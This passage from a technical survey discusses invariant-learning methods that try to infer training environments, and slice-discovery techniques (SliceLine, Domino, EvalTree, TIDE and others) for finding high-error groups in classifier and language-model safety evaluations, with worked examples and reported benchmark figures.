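The first two versions have the same pooled training data, and so do the last two. In each pair, XRM works better for one version and ordinary training for the other, but a developer could not tell from the training data which to use. XRM assumes that the feature a model learns fastest is spurious. That assumption evidently suits the four benchmarks, but high scores there don't show that it will suit a new dataset. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that checking a proposed division directly would require knowing the invariant feature, which the division is supposed to reveal.

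### Learning the division from an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues propose a method, also called ZIN, that uses one more piece of information about each example, such as its time or location. The method learns how to divide the data using only this auxiliary variable, while also learning features that work equally well in every part:

minimise over ω and Φ, maximise over ρ and ω₁ … ω_K:  R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ω_k, Φ) ]

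Here Φ extracts the features, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss on all the data. The function ρ maps an example's auxiliary value to the example's degree of membership in each of K environments, and Rₖ is the loss with each example weighted by its membership in environment k. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if that environment had its own classifier. It is zero if the shared classifier is the best one for that environment.

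Suppose each coloured digit has a date, with the first environment covering January to June and the second July to December. If shape is the cause, a model that uses only colour has an average loss of 0.423 with a shared classifier and 0.413 with a separate classifier for each half-year, so its penalty is 0.010. A model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty, so it has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 14. If colour is the cause, the shape model has the penalty instead, and the colour model has the lower penalised loss at any λ. We can therefore use the dates to tell whether shape or colour is the cause, which we could not do from the pooled images alone.

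ZIN requires two conditions:

1. Once the invariant features are known, the auxiliary variable gives no further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on the auxiliary variable changes that feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features, given some further assumptions, mainly that the model is flexible enough and every feature is informative. The conditions are also necessary, because ZIN can discard an invariant feature if the first fails and keep a spurious one if the second fails. The guarantees cover selecting features from a list and learning linear combinations of them, but not deep networks in general.

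In one experiment, Lin and colleagues violated the first condition. The task was to classify land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. Using location as the auxiliary variable gave 66.1% test accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Using six climate variables instead gave a smaller improvement, to 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate containing information about land cover itself. EIIL scored 64.8%, presumably because its reference model had learned spurious features.

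For a classifier of harmful prompts, the user reports discussed earlier would violate the first condition, and so would the date if the developer has changed its policy.

A variable that identifies each example individually is also unsuitable, because ρ could use it to produce the trivial split by label, in which even the true cause appears to vary. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL has this problem because it assigns each example to an environment separately. An exact timestamp could create the same problem, while a month is much safer. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves that, when each environment has only one example, the variance penalty used in V-REx can fail to identify the invariant feature with a probability of at least one in four.

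ZIN did nearly as well as IRM with true environment labels in a simulation where the spurious relation changed over time. In one setting, the invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature matched 99.9% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

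The second condition was harder to meet on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise smiling and the spurious feature was gender. With one auxiliary annotation, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may violate the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

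### Graph data with opposite variations

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found the same obstacle in graphs, such as molecules represented as networks of atoms. In their simplest case, each graph has an invariant part and a spurious part. They describe an environment by each part's error rate, the share of graphs in which that part disagrees with the label.

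In the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the first number is how often the invariant part disagrees with the label, and the second is how often the spurious part does. The spurious part is more reliable than the invariant part in the first environment and less reliable in the second. Mixing the environments equally gives (0.2, 0.2), so each part matches the label 80% of the time. In the coloured digits, someone could guess that the feature more strongly linked to the label was spurious. That guess isn't possible here, because both parts are equally linked to the label and swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged.

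Chen and colleagues add two assumptions to exclude such cases. Variation sufficiency requires that every spurious part's relation to the label differ between at least two environments. Variation consistency requires that the same kind of part, invariant or spurious, have the stronger link to the label in every environment. Their method, GALA, trains an assistant model and separates the graphs that model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two sets.

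Chen and colleagues state that variation consistency resolves the counterexample from ZIN. But both processes in that example satisfy both assumptions, because the spurious feature varies in each, and colour has the stronger link to the label in all four environments, whether it is the spurious feature or the cause. The identification must therefore depend on a further condition in their theorem, about how the assistant's correct and incorrect predictions separate the spurious parts. As with EIIL, an assistant that relies on colour separates the images usefully only when shape is the cause.

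GALA still outperformed ordinary training in the tests. When the invariant part matched the label 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. When the invariant part matched 80% of the time and the spurious part 60%, it reached 84.3%, compared with 77.3%. These results show that GALA can work whichever part matches the label more often. However, no two of the four synthetic datasets differed only in which part was invariant and which was spurious, so the experiment did not include the case that the impossibility result concerns.

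### Claims of identification without environment labels

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) claims to identify invariant features without environment labels or a separately supplied auxiliary variable. Its method, TIVA, looks for input features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data.

Suppose each coloured digit also has a border, thick in the first environment and thin in the second. Thickness is independent of the label, which is 1 half the time in both environments, but splitting the digits by thickness separates the environments perfectly. TIVA could then detect that colour's relation to the label changes between them while shape's does not.

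The proof assumes faithfulness, which means two variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a feature independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Such a feature also gives no further information about the label once the direct causes are known, so it meets ZIN's first condition. TIVA also requires that these independent features exist and that, for every spurious feature, some division of the data based on them changes the spurious feature's relation to the label. TIVA does not contradict the theorem, because both features in the original two-feature example predict the label and the example has nothing like the border.

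TIVA's results were mixed. On land cover, it reached about 68.3% accuracy in Africa and beat ZIN, but its inputs included the latitude and longitude that ZIN had used as auxiliary information. On the smiling task, the version of TIVA that learns new features reached 60.3% worst-case accuracy, while the version that selects existing features reached 45.7%, slightly below ordinary training.

Other work from 2024 onwards also relies on extra assumptions or has a different goal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, infer environments from the representations of an ordinarily trained model. They report preliminary results on the coloured digits that are comparable to those of methods with environment labels, but any such method must fail on one of the two versions if it receives only the pooled images. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution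 Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let the penalty's weight adjust during training. They prove that the solutions balance the loss against the penalty, but not that the solutions use the right features, and their version without environment labels takes its auxiliary variable from ZIN. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) is motivated by the assumption that an invariant representation exists, but its performance guarantees do not depend on this assumption and so do not identify the representation.

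### When the environments are known

Knowing the true environments makes it possible to identify the invariant features but doesn't guarantee it. In a simulation with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) found that two environments left two candidates, the first feature alone and both features together. Adding a third environment ruled out the second candidate. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions that exclude this kind of ambiguity. The relation must differ between environments if an invariant feature is left out or a spurious one is added, and a spurious feature must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing invariant one.

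How much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far the spurious features shift between environments. In one of their settings, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this shift, so halving the shift quadruples that number. If there is no shift, even unlimited data may not be enough.

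Zhou and colleagues also describe a computational obstacle. They construct datasets, some with only two environments, where an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a manageable number of examples but no efficient algorithm could. The result concerns the worst case and assumes that a related search problem is hard, which nobody has proved. Still, it means a method can fail even when the environments are well chosen.

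Before training, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether its constructed environments can be predicted from the inputs, since otherwise the invariance penalty would have nothing to act on. It also checks whether predictions made from the inputs account for the association between environment and label. All its environments passed, but the inputs include both invariant and spurious features, so passing doesn't establish that the invariant ones account for the association.

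### What an evaluator can still find

The impossibility result is about identifying which feature is invariant. An evaluator can still find slices with high failure rates, because that requires only a score for each response and some properties to group the examples by.

A model that relies only on colour is tested on the same 10,000 pooled images. In 6,750 of them, shape and colour indicate the same label, and the model is wrong on 375, or 5.6%. In the other 3,250, they indicate different labels, and the model is wrong on 1,125, or 34.6%. The slice with conflicting features has a lift of 29 percentage points. An evaluator can find this slice without environment labels, but the figures are the same whether shape or colour causes the label.

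The two processes lead to different forecasts, though. If colour is the cause, the model should keep failing on about 15% of images. If shape is the cause, the link between colour and label can reverse, and the model would fail on 90% of images in the coloured-digit test environment. The evaluator can report the weak slice but cannot tell from the pooled data which forecast is right.

An evaluator can also write new prompts that express the same intent in different words, for instance to test whether a filter for harmful requests reacts to the word "explosive". The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new prompts add information. To learn whether the word will still indicate harm among next year's users, the evaluator would need data from other periods or groups of users, or knowledge of why the word is associated with harm.

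## Searching for high-error slices in metadata and embeddings

An evaluator can find a weak slice without knowing which features are invariant, but there are too many possible slices to check by hand. Ten yes-or-no properties define 59,048 slices if each property can be required to be "yes", required to be "no" or ignored. Slice discovery methods automate the search. Some combine properties already recorded in the data file, such as language and length. Others search embeddings, which represent each example as a list of numbers so that similar examples lie close together.

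Searches over metadata and embeddings both use the model's failures to choose slices, so the failure rate measured on the same examples usually overestimates the slice's true rate. An evaluator should treat each slice found this way as a candidate, restate it as a property of the prompt, and measure its failure rate again on a holdout set.

### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a system that considers slices defined by property values joined with "and", such as "in Thai and longer than 500 words". It starts with single values, then tries pairs, triples and so on.

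Slice Finder compares each slice S with all the remaining examples, S′, in two ways. A significance test checks whether chance could explain the higher loss in S, with an adjustment for the number of slices tested. The effect size measures how large the difference is:

φ = √2 · (average loss in S − average loss in S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

Here σ²_S and σ²_S′ are the variances of the individual losses in each part. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the difference in the numerator is the slice's lift. An effect size of 1 means the two average losses are about one standard deviation apart.

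The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of slices to return. Slice Finder ranks slices with fewer properties first, then larger ones. It reports a slice that passes both tests without searching inside it, because any subset would be smaller and have more properties.

In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, a model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. A search can find the doctorate slice without anyone suspecting education beforehand, but only if the dataset records education.

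Chung and colleagues also tried two alternatives. A decision tree trained to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions gives readable slices, but they cannot overlap. If the tree first splits on language, it cannot return long prompts in all languages as one slice. Ordinary clustering did worse, with an average effect size of around zero, because similar examples do not necessarily have similar failure rates.

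### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the worst slice may be hidden inside one that Slice Finder has already reported. Their method ranks all slices by a single score:

score = α · (failure rate in S / overall failure rate − 1) − (1 − α) · (n/|S| − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the test set and |S| is the number in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with a high failure rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole test set scores 0. SliceLine returns the slices with the highest scores above 0, ignoring any with fewer than 32 examples or less than 1% of the test set.

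The weight α must be greater than 0.5. At 0.5, a slice that contains every failure scores 0 and all other slices score less, so the method would return nothing. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default, but Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments.

Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the data file records whether each prompt is in Thai, long, or framed as fiction. Considering only the "yes" values leaves seven slices:

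| Slice | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Score with α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 1.42 |
| Long | 300 | 32 | 10.7% | 0.96 |
| Fiction | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | −0.26 |
| Thai and long | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 4.90 |
| Long and fiction | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 0.23 |
| Thai and fiction | 20 | 4 | 20.0% | Too small |
| Thai, long and fiction | 10 | 4 | 40.0% | Too small |

SliceLine can find the best slice without checking all seven. After the three single properties, the best score is 1.42, for Thai. Any smaller slice within fiction has at most 6 failures. Even if all 6 fell in a slice of 32 prompts, the smallest size allowed, its score would be only 1.10. SliceLine therefore skips every combination that includes fiction. The only combination left to check is "Thai and long", which scores well above 1.42.

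This pruning never discards a slice that could have been among the top-ranked ones, and it makes very large searches possible. On advertising data with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million single-value slices met the minimum size, and searching combinations of up to six properties took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. When many columns are strongly correlated, however, slices can remain large even after several conditions are applied. Sagadeeva and Boehm therefore had to limit some searches to three or four properties, which can miss longer combinations.

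Slice Finder's result for the same prompts depends on the minimum effect size. The effect sizes are 0.395 for Thai prompts, 0.33 for long prompts, and 0.89 for long Thai prompts. With a minimum of 0.3, Slice Finder could report "Thai" and "long" as two separate problems and never test the combination. With a minimum of 0.4, neither passes alone, so the search continues to pairs and finds the combination.

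The difference matters for fixing the model. It fails on only 3 of the 130 shorter Thai prompts (2.3%), so collecting more Thai training data of every length would waste much of the effort. The slice with all three properties has an even higher failure rate, but it has only 10 prompts. With 4 failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

### GEORGE

A search over metadata columns can't find a framing that the data file doesn't record. A neural network computes an embedding from the full text or image, so the embedding may contain some of the missing information.

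*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method for finding groups within each labelled class. It trains a classifier, takes each example's features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. In a safety test, the classes could be requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. Clustering them separately would put unsafe answers and mistaken refusals in different clusters.

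Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subclasses with low accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than the usual criterion suggests, then filtered out those that looked spurious.

They also give a reason to expect the weak groups to be visible in the features. The classifier's prediction depends only on those features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. If its accuracy differs, the distributions must differ too, and a larger difference in accuracy means they are easier to separate. This argument applies only to the tested model's own features. If the developer provides no access to the model's internals, an evaluator has to use another model's embedding and has no such guarantee.

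On four image tasks, accuracy on the worst cluster was a useful estimate of accuracy on the worst true subclass. On average, it was less than half as far from the true figure as overall accuracy was. Retraining with the clusters as groups reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22%, compared with 51% when the true subclass labels were available.

### Spotlight

GEORGE forms clusters without using the errors directly, whereas Spotlight, the method in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), searches for errors from the start. It places a round region with a soft edge in the embedding, so that examples count less the further they are from the centre. It then moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss inside. The region must have a minimum size, or it could shrink around a single high-loss example.

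Spotlight needs only an embedding and a loss for each example, but the loss does not show what kind of mistake the model made. An unsafe answer and a mistaken refusal can have the same loss, so one region may contain both. *The Spotlight* also warns that the method can show that a model has systematic errors but cannot prove that it has none.

### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, separate the kinds of mistake by using the correct label and the model's prediction instead of the loss. Their method has three steps:

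1. Compute an embedding for each example with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space.
2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices, each with its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions.
3. Describe each weak slice with the phrase whose embedding fits it best.

The objective in step 2 is

maximise over φ:  Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

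The i-th example has embedding zᵢ, correct label yᵢ and model prediction ŷᵢ. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice j, and the other three probabilities measure how typical the example is of that slice. The embeddings in each slice follow a normal distribution. φ contains the parameters to estimate, including each slice's centre and its mix of labels and predictions. Fitting alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each slice and updating φ to match those estimates.

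The exponent γ controls the balance between finding errors and keeping similar examples together. Without it, an embedding, which can contribute 128 numbers per example, would outweigh the single label and prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. If the prediction "not a car" has a probability of 0.9 in one slice and 0.5 in another, that prediction multiplies the odds that an example belongs to the first slice rather than the second by 1.8 without the exponent and by about 357 with it. A larger γ tends to produce slices with more errors, but whose examples have less in common.

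Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. A slice with 50 missed cars and 50 false alarms would therefore rank last, even though every prediction is wrong, because "car" makes up half of both its predictions and its labels. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each slice with examples that nearly all have the same label and the same prediction.

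To describe a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice, so that the phrase is not simply "a car". In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues apply the method to a widely used image classifier that made 155 errors when detecting cars among 50,000 photographs. One slice consisted mostly of missed cars, and its phrases suggested that the photographs were taken from inside the car. Other slices contained racing cars and police vehicles. The images in another slice had nothing obvious in common.

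### How often Domino succeeds

Measuring how many weak slices a method misses takes more than a few good examples, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings, each with at least one known weak slice. Of these settings, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity.

Domino was tested on models made to fail on slices that were rare in the training data, had many wrong training labels, or went against a correlation. In one test of the third kind, a model was trained on photographs of celebrities selected so that people with glasses usually wore neckties. Among people without neckties, the model was correct for 99.1% overall but for only about half of those who wore glasses. The ten photographs that Domino ranked highest in one of its slices all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

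Across all settings, Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph settings, it ranked the slice's correct name, or a synonym, first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

The 36% may understate Domino's usefulness, because a trained model can have weak slices that nobody planted, and finding one of those counts as a miss. But real weaknesses may be harder to describe than the planted slices, which had clear names and, in the trained models, accuracy at least 10 points lower than on the other examples.

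Dividing the examples by correct label and prediction, without any embedding, worked better than Domino's mixture model on correlation slices in photographs. In the necktie setting, this division puts all the false alarms together, and most of those are probably people with glasses. An evaluator should therefore try this simple baseline before a more complicated search. On the rare and wrongly labelled slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did about twice as well as GEORGE, the next-best method.

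### Manifold compactness

People can name a slice more easily if its members resemble each other. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of this that does not require predefined groups. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and calculate

compactness of S = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. If the examples in a slice have, on average, six of their nearest neighbours in the same slice, its compactness is 6. A slice can score well even if it stretches across the embedding in a long curve, as long as neighbouring examples stay together. The variance of the embeddings would count such a slice as spread out.

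Their search method, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

maximise over w:  Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,  with Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, λ sets how much compactness matters, and α is now the largest share of the data the slice may contain. The slice consists of the examples with the highest weights. Because the method needs only a loss, an evaluator could use a harm score for open-ended responses as the loss.

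Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 of the published Domino settings. PlaneSpot, like Domino, clusters an embedding while taking errors into account. The figures show what share of the ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the planted slice:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
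| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness in every column. This is expected because it is the only one of the four that maximises compactness, so the agreement with planted slices is better evidence.

### CB-SLICE

A compact slice still needs an explanation. Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may name something that the tested model does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) takes its explanations from the tested model. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

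CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong predictions by altering each concept and measuring how much the prediction changes. It then clusters the misclassified examples by their scores on those concepts. Finally, it explains each cluster by naming the concepts that, if altered, would most affect whether an example belongs to it.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with known weak groups. For each group, they found the discovered slice whose ten highest-ranked examples matched it best. The table shows the results for models that learned the concepts and the labels together:

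| Dataset | Domino: top ten in the group | CB-SLICE: top ten in the group | Domino: whole slice in the group | CB-SLICE: whole slice in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| Celebrity photographs | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| Sums of two digits | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The last two columns show that a slice's top ten examples can match a known group better than the slice as a whole does. On Waterbirds, an average of six of Domino's top ten examples belonged to the known group, but only about a quarter of the whole slice did.

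The comparison gives CB-SLICE two advantages. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, whereas Domino divides all the examples, and the concept labels included the attributes that define the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. An evaluator with those labels could search them directly with SliceLine. CB-SLICE also can't examine an ordinary language model, which has no layer of named concepts that determines its answers.

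### Moving from images to text

Most of these methods were developed on images. Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, DEIM ("Discover, Explain, Improve"), to evaluate slice discovery on text classifiers, which had received much less attention.

Yu and colleagues also ran the four methods in their comparison on a text classifier trained on the CivilComments data. They searched the toxic and non-toxic comments separately, with these results:

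| Comments | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.2% | 90.9% |
| Domino's slice | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| Spotlight's slice | 48.6% | 91.0% |
| PlaneSpot's slice | 46.3% | 96.5% |
| MCSD's slice | 25.2% | 60.8% |

The older methods transferred poorly. The classifier scored only three to five points lower on Domino's slices than overall, and on non-toxic comments it was more accurate in PlaneSpot's slice than elsewhere. MCSD found slices where the classifier did much worse, but the comparison covers only one dataset, and the older methods' settings may not have suited text.

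To describe the toxic slice, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments in general. ChatGPT's answer and their own reading suggested that the slice contained mostly comments favourable to minority groups, some of which were still toxic, though twenty comments are not much evidence for that description. Both the CivilComments test and DEIM concern classifiers with a fixed set of labels, not models that produce free-form responses.

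### Do people draw the right conclusions?

An automated score can't show whether someone who looks at a slice will understand the failure. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The students saw 40 slices found by Domino and PlaneSpot and 20 random batches of errors. All came from a model that detects objects in photographs, and the errors were natural rather than planted.

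For each slice, three students looked at 20 photographs and wrote down a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They did not see Domino's own descriptions. Johnson and colleagues then looked for photographs that matched each hypothesis and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same kind of object in general.

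| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. A third of the hypotheses from random errors were correct, so reading through failures by hand is a useful starting point. Domino's slices still led to wrong hypotheses more than a quarter of the time, even though the students found these slices easier to describe.

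Students' hypotheses were also no more likely to be correct when they described the slice well. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the searches pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a language model fails on 5% of all prompts and also on 5% of the 1,000 prompts about cooking. A search could return 20 of those 50 cooking failures as a slice. Everyone would agree that the slice is about cooking, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model is bad at cooking. This also weakens the case for compactness as a measure of success, since those 20 prompts could be very compact.

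People also often disagreed about how to describe a slice. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%. An evaluator could ask several people to describe each slice, then test every description. People may find it harder to agree on safety failures in long conversations than on the everyday objects the students looked at.

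### When the embedding does not contain the cause

A search of an embedding can find a high-error group only if its members lie near each other. Said and Sani wrote each request in four framings, and on average framing affected safety far more than language did. If an embedding mainly represents topic, it will place the four versions of each request together. Every cluster will then have the same mix of framings, and the search will miss the effect of framing, which is the largest in the data. It could also miss the effect of a request's position in a long document for the same reason.

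Using the tested model's own features does not always solve this. In the Domino experiments on photographs, the tested classifier's features did nearly 15 points worse than CLIP at placing members of the planted slice in the top ten, though the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that relies on glasses to detect neckties probably represents glasses in its features. A model is less likely to represent a rare subclass that it never learned to recognise. An evaluator with access to the model's features should search both those features and an outside embedding.

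### When a slice has several causes

Even when the examples a model gets wrong lie close together, they may fail for different reasons. Konforti and colleagues found that their Waterbirds model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors, as the dataset's known weak groups suggest it would. In one slice of errors, the model had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the combination of size and background misled the model, and the label "water background" would explain the slice only in part.

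Some apparent failures may be scoring errors. Several of the 155 errors in the car example were photographs of cars that had been labelled as something else. In a safety evaluation, a scoring model that misinterprets medical slang could make a cluster of good answers look unsafe. Reading the responses in a slice, including those scored as safe, can reveal such errors before anyone tries to fix the tested model.

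An evaluator can also test the search by planting a failure, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did with simulated predictions. For example, the evaluator could take prompts framed as fiction, mark a random 30% of their responses as unsafe in a copy of the results, and run the search on the copy. If the search does not return the fiction prompts, then its failure to find real problems of that kind is only weak evidence that none exist.

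## Finding and naming slices in language model outputs

Researchers developed most slice-search methods for classifiers, whose outputs a program can compare with the correct labels. A language model's answer to "How do I get rid of the wasps in my loft?" has no single correct wording, so a person or a second model has to judge whether it is safe.

The slice also needs a description that other people can apply. A list of 200 prompt IDs is enough to compute a failure rate, but a developer who wants to collect similar prompts, or test next year's model on them, needs a description such as "asks for medical advice on behalf of a child".

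Some methods have a language model propose the groups and label every example. Others extract sparse features from embeddings, cluster the content together with the model's predictions, or ask a person to confirm a few members.

### A tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, start from a benchmark and one model's score on every item. Their method builds a tree of skills in four stages:

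1. A language model describes the skill that each item requires, leaving out the item's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again, down to single items.
4. Working upwards, a language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it.

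EvalTree uses the model's scores only after the tree is complete. Starting from the top, it tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold that the user chooses. It reports a group only if all of its direct subgroups that are large enough are also below the threshold. If a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic arithmetic, EvalTree continues down the tree and may report only abstract algebra.

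On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods that produce flat lists of weaknesses. Models consistently did worse on the weaknesses EvalTree named than on those the earlier methods named, both on MATH and on 10,000 real conversations. For a list of 20 weaknesses on MATH, the earlier methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree in calls to language models.

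EvalTree does not correct its tests for the number of groups it examines. Among 100 groups whose true accuracy equals the threshold, about five would fall significantly below it by chance at the usual 5% level, so a reported weakness needs confirmation on fresh data. Like an embedding that mainly represents topic, EvalTree's first stage can also discard the cause of a failure. For example, it may give a plain request and one framed as fiction the same description, "explaining a chemical process".

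A tree can also reveal a fault in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group that EvalTree described as ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B. Many requests in the group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to correct this apparent weakness would have made it less safe.

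### Choosing the splits by their scores

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, a paper from October, use the scores while they build the tree. At each step, a language model reads a group of test items with their reference answers, proposes several ways to divide them, and assigns every item to a part under each proposal. The model never sees the tested models' responses, so the slices describe the prompts. TIDE then compares the proposals by how much each one reduces the variance of the scores. For a single tested model, the reduction is

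gain = V(B) − Σₖ (|Bₖ| / |B|) · V(Bₖ)

where B is the group, Bₖ is its k-th part, |B| and |Bₖ| are their sizes, and V is the variance of the scores. If the scores are pass or fail, V equals p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, so V is 0.09. One proposal divides the prompts by topic into two halves, with failure rates of 11% and 9%, for a gain of 0.0001. Another separates the 250 prompts framed as fiction from the other 750, with failure rates of 34% and 2%, for a gain of 0.0192. TIDE also penalises uneven divisions, to avoid tiny slices, but it would still choose the second proposal unless the user set a very heavy penalty. When several models are tested, TIDE also rewards divisions that bring out differences between them.

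Chen, Li and colleagues built each tree from 1,500 items and measured the weak slices on another 1,500. The table shows their results on BBQ, a benchmark of questions designed to reveal social bias. A larger drop means the method found a weaker slice, and a negative drop means the slice was easier than the benchmark as a whole.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Drop in EvalTree's weak slices, in points | Drop in TIDE's weak slices, in points |
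|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 95.60% | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.80% | −1.80 | 15.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.73% | 1.29 | 9.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.47% | 4.72 | 8.38 |
| Qwen-Plus | 89.47% | 2.51 | 37.91 |

Qwen-Plus answered 89% of questions correctly overall, but only about 52% of those in its weak slices. Across four benchmarks and five models, TIDE's slices were weaker than EvalTree's in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

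The scores matter much more than the proposals. When Chen, Li and colleagues picked at random from the same proposed divisions instead of using the scores, the average drop fell from 13.59 points to 1.53. But scoring can only select among properties that the language model has proposed, which may not include an unusual turn of phrase. All four benchmarks also consist of single English questions that a program can mark, so the results may not apply to long conversations that need a judge.

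### Whether the description fits

A slice with a high failure rate can still have a misleading name. In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how well names fit their slices. Their method pairs the most similar prompts and has a language model write the most specific request that covers both. It then pairs those requests in the same way until only one remains.

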